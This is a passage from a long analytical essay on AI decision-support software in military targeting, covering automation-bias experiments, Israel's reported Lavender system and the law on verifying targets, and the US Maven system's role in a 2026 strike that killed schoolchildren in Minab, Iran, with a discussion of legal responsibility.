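Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI. But many participants had good reason to take advice, because on average they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing.

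Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the answer from the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilian group.

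These percentages cover all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the adjusted estimates are about twice as high, at 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. According to the study, both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it.

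The cadets seemed to use the advice more sensibly. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had extensive training and testing, which made almost no difference to the comparison group. The cadets also knew more about AI, and their military education may have helped, but the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets were also taking a short survey for a little course credit, which is very different from approving dozens of strikes a day in the weeks after a massacre.

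Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They summarise earlier research that found some military groups trusted AI in theory but had conservative views about how to use and oversee it. Neither their results nor the earlier research establishes how serving officers behave when the software is usually right. In a 2016 review, Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. B. described a similar change in his unit, where officers at first checked whether Lavender had made a mistake and later relied on it.

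Kahn and colleagues distinguish between a person who trusts software too much and an organisation that orders its staff to trust it more than its accuracy warrants. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said the army had asked them to treat Lavender's output almost as an order. If their account is right, better training would not solve the problem, because an officer who follows such an instruction may already understand the software's weaknesses.

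### The duty to verify a recommended target

The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target probably binds Israel as customary law. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, applies this duty to Lavender as the press described it, without assuming the description is accurate. He argues that the duty covers every stage, from deciding which groups are lawful targets to finding a particular person, because a mistake at any stage can kill a civilian.

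People probably made the first decision, to treat every member of the two military wings as a target, without Lavender's help. The IDF is right that the law allows attacks on members of an organised armed group such as Hamas's military wing. But police officers and civil defence workers are normally civilians. If the training data mixed them with fighters, the software would have learned to identify a wider group than the law allows the IDF to attack.

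The next stage is choosing how to recognise a member. Changing phones every few months may be more common among militants than other people, but it does not make anyone a lawful target. Wolf calls such a sign a proxy. Armies have always used proxies, and a uniform is usually a very good one. Hamas fighters often cannot be recognised by a uniform, so the software has to combine many weak signs. Wolf accepts this in principle if the combination is reliable enough, and considers measuring its errors the first precaution.

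In Wolf's example, setting the threshold so that a person must show every sign produces a list on which 99 per cent are real targets, but it misses half of the targets in the population. A lower threshold finds more of them but puts more civilians on the list. A commander has to weigh the extra civilians against the missed fighters. Lowering the threshold because the day's list is short, as B. described, skips that comparison.

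An officer reviewing the list can judge whether the result is plausible from the same data the software used, or can check something the software did not use. The reported check of a person's sex is of the second kind. Suppose that in the invented population half of the 9,700 wrongly flagged civilians are women and all the fighters are men. The check would remove 4,850 women and reduce the share of civilians on the list from 26 to 15 per cent, but all 4,850 wrongly flagged men would remain on it.

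Whether the law requires a longer check depends on the word "feasible". Wolf takes it to mean weighing the civilian lives a precaution would save against its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets. One of +972 Magazine's sources defended the short checks by saying that junior militants were too unimportant to be worth an officer's time. Under Wolf's test, their unimportance is a reason to check for longer, because the army loses less if a strike on them comes late or never happens.

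Fifty officers working ten hours a day could have spent ten minutes checking each of 37,000 people in a little over twelve days. Kochavi has said that the IDF's targeting division includes hundreds of officers and soldiers. They had other work to do in a war, and ten minutes might not have exposed every error, but given these numbers, it is hard to argue that the army could manage only 20 seconds per person.

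Locating the target can also introduce errors. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, and the air force then bombed that person's home. Checking who was using the phone shortly before the strike might therefore have prevented more wrongful deaths than rechecking the rating.

If the IDF's description of its procedures is accurate, analysts already do much of what Wolf recommends. Its published account does not give the time analysts spend on each suggestion or the number they reject. Those figures would show whether officers relied on the software as heavily as banks relied on SCHUFA's credit scores.

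### Proportionality with a number fixed in advance

Even when a man is verified as a militant, bombing his home can be unlawful because of the expected harm to his family and neighbours. Two officers told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks of the war, the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender had marked. B. said the number began at 15, fell to five and later rose again. The magazine's earlier investigation described a similar method, in which an order called "Collateral Damage 5" authorised strikes on any target with no more than five predicted civilian deaths recorded in its file. The IDF denies using such categories and says it weighs the expected harm and military advantage of each strike.

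A fixed limit on expected civilian deaths is not unlawful in itself. US forces fighting Islamic State used one to decide when a strike needed a more senior officer's approval. Peter Gersten, an American general in that campaign, said that he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for an attack expected to kill 15 civilians, and that the usual limit for a low-level commander was zero. In the Israeli officers' account, however, a strike with an estimate below the limit could go ahead without anyone weighing that target's importance. This amounts to deciding in advance how many civilians may be killed for each militant, whether he fires rockets or guards a gate.

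The limit on civilian deaths per strike can matter more than the software's accuracy. In a hypothetical example, the army strikes ten men marked by the software, each at home with 15 civilians, and everyone inside dies. If one of the ten men is not a militant, the strikes kill nine militants and 151 civilians, or nearly 17 civilians for each militant. Perfect software would reduce this only to 15. With the same software, striking only homes with five other people inside would reduce it to fewer than six.

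A limit of 15 means little if nobody knows whether the building contains five people or 40. B. said that in the first week officers did not really count the people in each house, because they could not tell who was at home. Striking targets at home also increased the danger to their families. Wolf notes that this choice appears to maximise civilian harm, which raises a separate question under the duty to minimise it.

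### Could this software spare civilians?

The IDF argues that its tools make intelligence work more precise and reduce errors. When it announced its use of the Gospel in 2023, it promised "minimal damage to non-combatants". Critics quoted in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) called the system unproven at best. Software can connect reports that an analyst would never see together, and it does not get tired or angry. B. criticised much of the bombing but said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

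Wolf likewise sees no inherent reason why software should flag more civilians than people do. Ignoring a machine can also be fatal. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

The argument is plausible, but the reported 90 per cent neither proves nor disproves it. To test it, the IDF would need to compare Lavender's mistakes with those of experienced analysts working on the same kind of target without it. That is difficult for junior militants, because the army had rarely tried to identify them individually before the war. The officers said that it had previously struck family homes only when targeting senior commanders, and only after a long process of cross-checking. Without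 a quick decision by software, many of the people on the list would probably not have been attacked.

A lower error rate can also coincide with more deaths. If software halves the proportion of strikes that are mistaken but lets an army carry out four times as many strikes, the number of mistaken strikes doubles. An army could instead use the time it saves to examine each target more closely. But according to B., his superiors wanted more targets and shouted at officers who did not supply them fast enough.

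## The Maven Smart System and the strike on the school in Minab

The US military uses its own software for proposing targets, the Maven Smart System, made by the American data company Palantir. Planners used it to prepare Operation Epic Fury, the attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. On the first morning, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In Gaza, the dispute is about how closely officers checked the software's proposals, but several groups of people reportedly reviewed the Minab target and approved it because they trusted an old record that listed the school as a military site.

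### From drone video to target lists

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who had more drone video than they could watch. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* recounts that Google did the early work but withdrew in 2018 under pressure from employees who did not want to help the military, and that Palantir took over. The early software recognised objects in video. Palantir's version also lets a planner see satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, logistics data and intelligence databases in one place.

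*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) describes a five-year contract that opened the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Another official credited Maven with helping to hit 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, or about 340 a day. In March the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a permanent programme, which makes long-term funding easier. Poland has since agreed to pay about $300 million to use it throughout its armed forces, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*.

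US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had already used Maven in February 2024 to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, cites reports that American strikes in Iraq damaged a field hospital and killed up to five medical workers from the Popular Mobilisation Forces, Iranian-backed units that Iraq has partly absorbed into the state. One Iraqi told Airwars that the US had offered no apology. Maven's use in the campaign does not prove that the software identified the places where these people died.

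The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, and below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Military Times repeated these figures after the Minab strike, but they measure how well an earlier version recognised objects in images, and its developers have had two years to improve it. The figures also have little bearing on Minab, where published accounts attribute the error to an old database entry rather than to a program that misread an image.

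### What Maven does, and what Claude did inside it

Maven's main functions are to generate possible targets, match them with weapons, and assess the damage after a strike, according to Defense One. To find targets, it compares classified databases with open sources, which may include social media posts. Before the attack on Iran, it suggested targets, supplied their coordinates, and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

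People still made the formal decisions. The American process follows much the same steps as the imagined warehouse strike. Intelligence staff also draw up no-strike lists of places such as schools, according to Shashank Joshi of The Economist, whom Defense One cites.

Maven speeds up several of these steps, but Pentagon policy still requires a person to select every target, and a three-star commander usually gives approval. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". However, a no-strike list protects a school only if someone has recorded the building as a school.

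The American version of Maven also included Claude, Anthropic's large language model. Reports differ on how much Claude did. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it as a tool that quickly scans and summarises documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that it helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. Defense One describes it as an add-on that makes Maven's other parts easier to use together.

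Other reports give Claude a much larger role, but they have weaker support than the more modest descriptions. Military Times wrote, without giving a source, that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but the Washington Post attributes those suggestions to Maven as a whole.

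The Pentagon should still answer the claim about legal justifications, because a lawyer with little time may do no more than edit a draft that already argues for the strike. None of these reports establishes that Claude played any part in choosing the school, and the Pentagon was already replacing Claude because of a dispute with Anthropic.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that a barrier separating the building from the base was added between 2013 and 2016. According to the New York Times, nearby watchtowers were also removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was added on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school had its own website and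 was active on social media.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the American database of possible targets. Each location has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for the Minab site was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, the pseudonymous blogger dolos assumes that the whole compound received a single number while the building was still part of it. This is a guess, but it would explain why the building remained a target after the wall went up.

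In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes in Minab and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the target database. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report on the inquiry, writes that the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which focused on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea.

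By February 2026 there was very little time to find the mistake. Talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, and the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming first attack. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days, according to The New Indian Express, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation published in September. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, told ABC 17 News that Central Command had built its system to attack that many every day, "with the capacity to do even more".

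Several checks could still have exposed the error. Press accounts of the inquiry, which the Pentagon has not published, describe them as follows:

| Check | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| Comparing old DIA data with recent satellite images | Officers should do this when the data is old, but the images they used were seven years old |
| Target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence | It is unclear whether anyone requested it |
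| Reviews by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders | These took place, and confidence that the site was military stayed high |
| Review by Central Command's civilian-harm team | Nobody on the team looked at the site |

A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. But vetting is optional, so a commander who skipped it would not necessarily have broken a rule.

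The human reviews were less independent of each other than one might expect from their number. A lawyer who receives a file on an IRGC building can ask whether the IRGC is a lawful target and how large the blast will be, but has no particular reason to ask whether the building is a school. If five people review a target using the same wrong entry, the fifth is hardly more likely than the first to notice the error. To catch it, somebody had to look at the site again or check a source that did not depend on the database.

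The civilian-harm team might have found the school, because its job was to ask who lived and worked near a target. The Pentagon had cut the team from ten people to one. If the approvals took four days of ten hours each, ten people dividing 1,000 targets among them could have spent 24 minutes on each, while one person would have had 2.4 minutes. Nobody knows whether a full team would have found the school, but 24 minutes is enough time to search online and look at a recent image.

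This cut was part of a wider reversal. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and then hired about 166 people to carry it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later scrapped most of this work. According to Military Times, he cut about 90 per cent of the staff at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which was meant to spread good practice through the armed forces.

### The strike and the number of deaths

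The provincial governor said the missiles hit the school at about 10.45 am, roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began. But Abdollah Karyanipak, a municipal employee, told the Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11.20, after it had phoned to ask parents to collect their children, and was waiting at the front door when the first missile struck. His two sons, aged seven and eight, died. Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* counts three missiles on the compound and estimates that between 170 and 264 pupils were there.

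Reported death tolls vary. On 9 March, AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) gave Iran's count as more than 150. Two days later, the Washington Post reported at least 175, citing Iranian state media. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) then reported at least 165, and later in March Military Times reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials.

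In early April the prosecutor in Minab gave what he called the final toll, 156 dead. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists them as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of one of the teachers. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The UN-backed mission that found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime also reports more than 150 dead.

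The prosecutor's figure is probably the best available, because it came later and with a list of who the victims were, but it still comes from one side in the war. AFP said its reporters could not reach the site to check the toll, because foreign media need explicit permission from the Iranian authorities. The list contains 73 boys and 47 girls, contrary to the common description of the victims as mainly schoolgirls.

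### Competing explanations

Almost everyone who has investigated the strike accepts that the target record was out of date. They disagree about why nobody noticed.

The first detailed accounts played down the role of AI. In March, officials told the New York Times that investigators had looked at AI models and other software, and that the mistake was more likely a common human error. The newspaper compared it with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three people and happened without any AI. The CIA had used old maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

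Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people who knew about parts of the campaign, went further and blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain the target lists. Their evidence on the old record is good, and later reports have confirmed it. They were less certain about the last days before the strike. Much of what they said described normal practice, such as the final check reviewers would have made of each target in the 24 to 48 hours beforehand. They did not know whether anyone had asked for a computer comparison of old and new images.

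Bloomberg's September investigation relied on officials involved in the Pentagon's own inquiry. They also described faulty intelligence and old images, but said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI. Hindustan Times reported that these staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know than the earlier ones, although they too were anonymous.

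This is an unusual form of automation bias. In the experiments with aircraft pictures, people accepted a wrong answer from the software, whereas in the Minab strike, if the officials are right, people took the absence of a warning to mean that the record was sound. Old data and too much trust in software may both have contributed, so Bloomberg's account mostly adds to Albergotti's. But it undermines his headline, because it gives AI an indirect part in the failure even if no AI system chose the school.

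Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. The public evidence supports the company on the data, which came from the DIA. Its claim about finding flaws is harder to assess, because it depends on what Palantir promised and what its training led users to expect. If the manuals made clear that Maven did not check the age of a record, the fault lies mainly with Central Command. If sales staff said Maven would notice outdated records, Palantir shares the blame. The contract and the training material would help to settle this.

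In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) argues that the Pentagon used a badly flawed process for selecting targets after dismantling the work meant to improve it. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification had caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Better identification would therefore have saved civilians and helped the military waste fewer weapons on the wrong buildings.

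Crootof wrote in April and had no inside knowledge of the Minab strike, but Bloomberg later found that the civilian-harm team never saw the site, which supports her case. Her example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner, is weaker. She presents it as automation bias because the ship's system labelled the aircraft a fighter, but Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected a correct identification. The two accounts cannot both be right, so the Vincennes is poor evidence on whether people trust machines too much.

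Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. This suggests that the shortage of people to check targets began long before Hegseth's cuts, although the cuts made it worse.

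The most convincing explanation combines these findings. The DIA's record was wrong, the order for a very large first attack left little time to correct it, and the people who might have doubted it had either lost their jobs or assumed that software was checking it. The Pentagon could test this explanation by publishing its report. For several months officials have described the inquiry as nearly complete, but Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would stay private until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In October the Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on. CNN also found that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran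 school strike*.

The House of Representatives' defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a House committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could delay this by calling the investigation unfinished. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to Banner & Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk*, so from January committees with less reason to protect the administration will be able to demand the report.

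### Would more AI have caught the error?

Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake. He says a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school, and software can do both much faster than people. Reuters did find the school in Iranian business listings.

The US military already had AI with access to many sources, yet the school stayed on the list. Software finds an outdated record only if somebody has designed it to look for one and connected it to the right data. An analyst had spotted the change in 2019 without a more advanced model, and the analyst's note would have been useful in 2026 if the two databases had been connected.

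Some protection does not require AI. A rule could block any target whose latest image is more than a year old until somebody has looked at a new one, much like the automatic limits that US law required of Knight Capital. The rule would also delay strikes on many genuine military sites, and a commander in a hurry would want the power to override it. To do so, the commander would at least have to decide knowingly to attack on the basis of old images.

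More sophisticated checks could help direct people's attention. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 target records are out of date, and that software correctly flags 90 per cent of these but also flags 10 per cent of the up-to-date ones. The software would produce 116 warnings, 18 of them correct. If each check took half an hour, staff could investigate all the warnings in 58 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list, which is a good reason to use the software. But it would still miss two outdated records, and reviewers might examine those less carefully because they carried no warning. Some of the staff reportedly treated Maven this way before the Minab strike.

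After the strike, Palantir developed new tools for Maven. A source told Bloomberg that the tools re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify the target, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The company has made civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). The new tools suggest that Palantir could have offered such a check earlier if the Pentagon had asked for it, but they do not prove that the old version was defective, since companies often add functions after an accident.

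If the new tools caught the error in the Minab record, that would be weak evidence that they work, because the developers knew about that mistake when they built them. A fairer test would use old target lists with errors the developers had never seen, and count false warnings as well as errors found. Poland could run a version of this test before relying on its new system. It knows which former barracks on its territory are now schools, and could enter them under their old labels and count how many the software flags.

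## Who is legally responsible for the Minab strike?

No court has ruled on the Minab strike. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the lawyers writing about it depend on press accounts. According to those accounts, American forces meant to hit the building but believed it was still part of a naval base. Responsibility could fall on the United States as a state, on the people who prepared the strike, on their commanders, or on Palantir, which supplied the software. A state can be responsible even if nobody committed a crime, but a court usually has to establish what a person knew before convicting them.

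### What the UN mission found

The UN Human Rights Council created a fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022 to investigate abuses connected with that year's protests and preserve evidence for possible legal proceedings (UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, 2024). On 17 September 2026 its three independent experts accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity. They also found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the US had committed a war crime in two strikes on 28 February. One hit the school, and the other hit a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, where the experts counted 22 dead. US Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

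The US did not answer the mission's requests for information, according to Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex*. The experts attributed the Minab strike to the US partly because no other party to the war has Tomahawk missiles, and partly because of press reports about the Pentagon's preliminary findings. Survivors described two hits on the school, and the experts concluded that it was "the intended point of impact", according to MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*. That rules out a missile aimed at the base next door. The people who chose the building may still not have known it was a school, although *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) could give the impression that they did, because it says the US intentionally targeted a school building.

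An attack with a precise missile can be indiscriminate under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I. An attack meets the definition if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited to one. The experts objected to the Lamerd strike because the weapon scattered tungsten pellets over a wide area. At Minab the weapon was accurate, but the US had not verified that the building was a military objective.

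The experts also had to decide how blameworthy this failure was. Negligence means overlooking a risk that a careful person would have noticed, while recklessness means knowing about the risk and accepting it. The experts found that the failure to update the target database and check the building "went beyond mere negligence", and that the US attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". In their view, this made the attack wilful. Besides the outdated data, they cited statements by President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth as signs that protecting civilians had become a lower priority.

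There is strong evidence of negligence but weaker evidence of awareness. Hegseth's remarks about "stupid rules of engagement" show an attitude at the top of the Pentagon, but they do not prove that anyone who worked on this target suspected the record was wrong. The seven-year-old images would be better evidence of awareness if the officers who used them knew how old they were.

The mission also attributed awareness to "the US" as a whole. An analyst had recorded the changes at the site in 2019, and other people planned the attack in 2026. Together they knew enough to save the school, but perhaps no single person did. Combining their knowledge is reasonable when judging a state, but a criminal court could not convict an officer because of a note the officer never saw.

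Article 85 of the Protocol poses a further difficulty because it counts indiscriminate attacks as grave breaches only if the attacker knows they will cause excessive civilian harm. This is hard to prove against people who thought they were bombing a barracks, so the mission's finding needs support from the wider customary law on war crimes. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, the law professor Gabor Rona (2026) thinks the experts could have argued their case more convincingly, even though he had argued in March that the strike was probably unlawful.

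The US rejected the findings. A White House spokesperson said the Human Rights Council had been "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in this conflict. The State Department said it gave the report no credibility because the US had withdrawn from the council. In the remarks Gulf News quoted, neither disputed that the target record was out of date.

The mission cannot put anyone on trial, order compensation or make the Pentagon hand over documents, and its report is not legally binding. Its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than the one a criminal court would apply. But a prosecutor or a future government could use the evidence the mission has gathered.

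### What the United States owes

A state is responsible if its conduct breaks an international obligation. Whatever its armed forces do in a war counts as the state's conduct, whether an officer or a program put the building on the list. The mission did not need to prove recklessness to establish state responsibility.

The rule the US is most likely to have broken is the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, considers it almost certain that the US broke this rule, which it accepts as customary law. Just Security agrees, because the target was a fixed building in a place the US could observe, and ordinary commercial images showed a school. The two analyses differ on the rule of distinction between civilian and military targets. Rona doubts that an honest mistake breaks that rule, while Just Security thinks that hitting a civilian building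 breaks it on its face, although the US makes allowance for a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was military.

The Pentagon's law of war manual offers the US its best defence. Kumar (2026) explains in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that, under the manual, personnel are to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones in good faith, using the information available to them at the time. This standard could protect a planner who saw only the old record. It helps the government much less, because the government had the correct information in a system it had failed to connect to the target database.

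Iran's conduct does not change this, because under Article 51 of the Protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its duty to take precautions. Article 58 requires states to keep civilians away from military objectives as far as feasible, and the introduction to Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) raises the question of why Iran would place a school next to a military base.

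A state that breaks the law of war owes full reparation, and the mission urged both the US and Iran to compensate victims fully, as Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports. It is hard to find a body that can order payment. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. The US withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s and later ended the treaty with Iran that had given the court jurisdiction in several earlier cases. The US also has a veto in the Security Council.

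The most useful precedent is the case of the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. Iran sued the US at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The US paid $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians who died, or about $250,000 each, without admitting liability. A similar settlement is probably the best hope for the families in Minab, but the earlier one took nearly eight years, and the two countries were not at war at the time.

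The US must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations. UN Special Rapporteurs (2026), independent experts on subjects such as education and unlawful killings, raised this duty in a letter to the US government in July. Six days earlier, Trump had suggested to Fox News that nobody would ever be able to establish what had happened, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon's inquiry is administrative, conducted under an army regulation and led by a general from outside the chain of command involved. It can establish facts and recommend action, but Kumar points out that earlier such inquiries, from Belgrade in 1999 to the Syrian town of Baghuz in 2019, never examined the attacks as possible war crimes.

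### What the planners would have had to know

Criminal law deals with one person at a time. Suppose an officer approved the file on the school. The officer's possible guilt depends on what went through their mind:

| State of mind | What the officer would have thought | Offence it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Intent or knowledge | The building is a school, and we will strike it | A war crime, under almost any definition |
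| Recklessness | The record may well be wrong, but we will strike anyway | A war crime under the Yugoslavia tribunal's case law, though lawyers dispute this elsewhere |
| Negligence | The officer had no doubts, but a careful officer would have | Dereliction of duty under US military law |
| No fault | The officer had no doubts after every feasible check | None |

The strictest standard is in the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Article 30 normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". On the usual reading, knowing that it might occur is not enough. Just Security concludes that a mistake caused by an old database entry falls well short of intentionally attacking civilians, at least if nobody in the chain knew about the school.

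The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was less strict. In 2003 its judges convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces had shelled and sniped at the people of Sarajevo, and held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. Kumar also cites the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, who argued that a court could convict a person who shells a town while taking a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians. Both examples differ from Minab because anyone who shells a town knows that civilians live there, while the Minab planners may have pictured only a naval base.

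Marta Bo, a researcher interviewed for the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), thinks a court could infer the missing awareness. She argues that the failures were so obvious and the result so foreseeable that it would be hard to deny that the planners at least consciously accepted the risk. She is right that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of recklessness. But if each reviewer assumes that somebody else has checked, the group can make an enormous mistake without any of them suspecting it. A prosecutor would need more specific evidence, such as a message warning that the images were old.

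The narrower view of recklessness applies in US military law, where "willfully" generally means deliberately. The armed forces used similar reasoning after an American aircraft repeatedly struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Their investigation found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but it did not treat the attack as a war crime because, in the military's words, that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts". According to Kumar, the people involved received minimal discipline.

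A charge of dereliction of duty looks more realistic. Under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, prosecutors have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They don't have to prove that anyone intended to hit a school. If one officer was responsible for checking the age of the images and did not do so, this offence would fit, although it would treat the deaths of more than 150 people as a failure to do one's job. It also applies only to people in uniform, so a civilian intelligence analyst who neglected the record could not be charged with it.

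### Courts that could try an American

The ICC has no jurisdiction now, because neither the US nor Iran has joined it. Iran could change this by accepting the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, as Ukraine did before it became a member. But Iran has a strong reason not to, because the court could then also examine crimes by Iranian officials, whom the UN mission accuses of murder and torture.

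American civilian courts could try a case under the War Crimes Act of 1996. Rona argues that the act covers Minab because it incorporates a 1907 rule requiring attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. The rule does not mention schools, but Rona thinks that a school, especially in an Islamic republic, would qualify. The argument is ingenious, though courts are usually reluctant to stretch the definition of a crime. Just Security looks at other parts of the act and stresses that it covers intentional killing and excludes collateral damage.

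Rona sees no prospect of a prosecution under the present administration. But the act sets no time limit when a war crime causes death, so a later administration could bring charges unless a president has pardoned the people involved. The Justice Department did not use the act until 2023, when it charged four men fighting for Russia with torturing an American in Ukraine.

Other countries may be able to try foreigners for war crimes committed abroad, so an American involved in the strike could be arrested while travelling, even years after leaving the armed forces. The court would still need evidence of what the person knew, and most of that evidence is in classified American files.

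### What a commander should have known about Maven

Under the rule of command responsibility in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" that the forces were committing crimes or about to, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Negligence can therefore be enough for a commander such as Admiral Cooper of Central Command. Just Security describes a stricter test, which Article 28 applies to civilian superiors, under which the superior must have known or consciously disregarded clear information. Lawyers could argue over which test fits Hegseth, who is a civilian but belongs to the military chain of command.

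The lower standard is of limited use against Cooper, because command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If every subordinate honestly believed that the school was a barracks, there may have been no war crime for Cooper to answer for. Rona nevertheless thinks the people who set the policies are easier to prosecute than the people who launched the missiles. For instance, a prosecutor might use Hegseth's call for "maximum lethality over tepid legality" against him, but would have to show that it led to rule changes and that those changes caused the strike.

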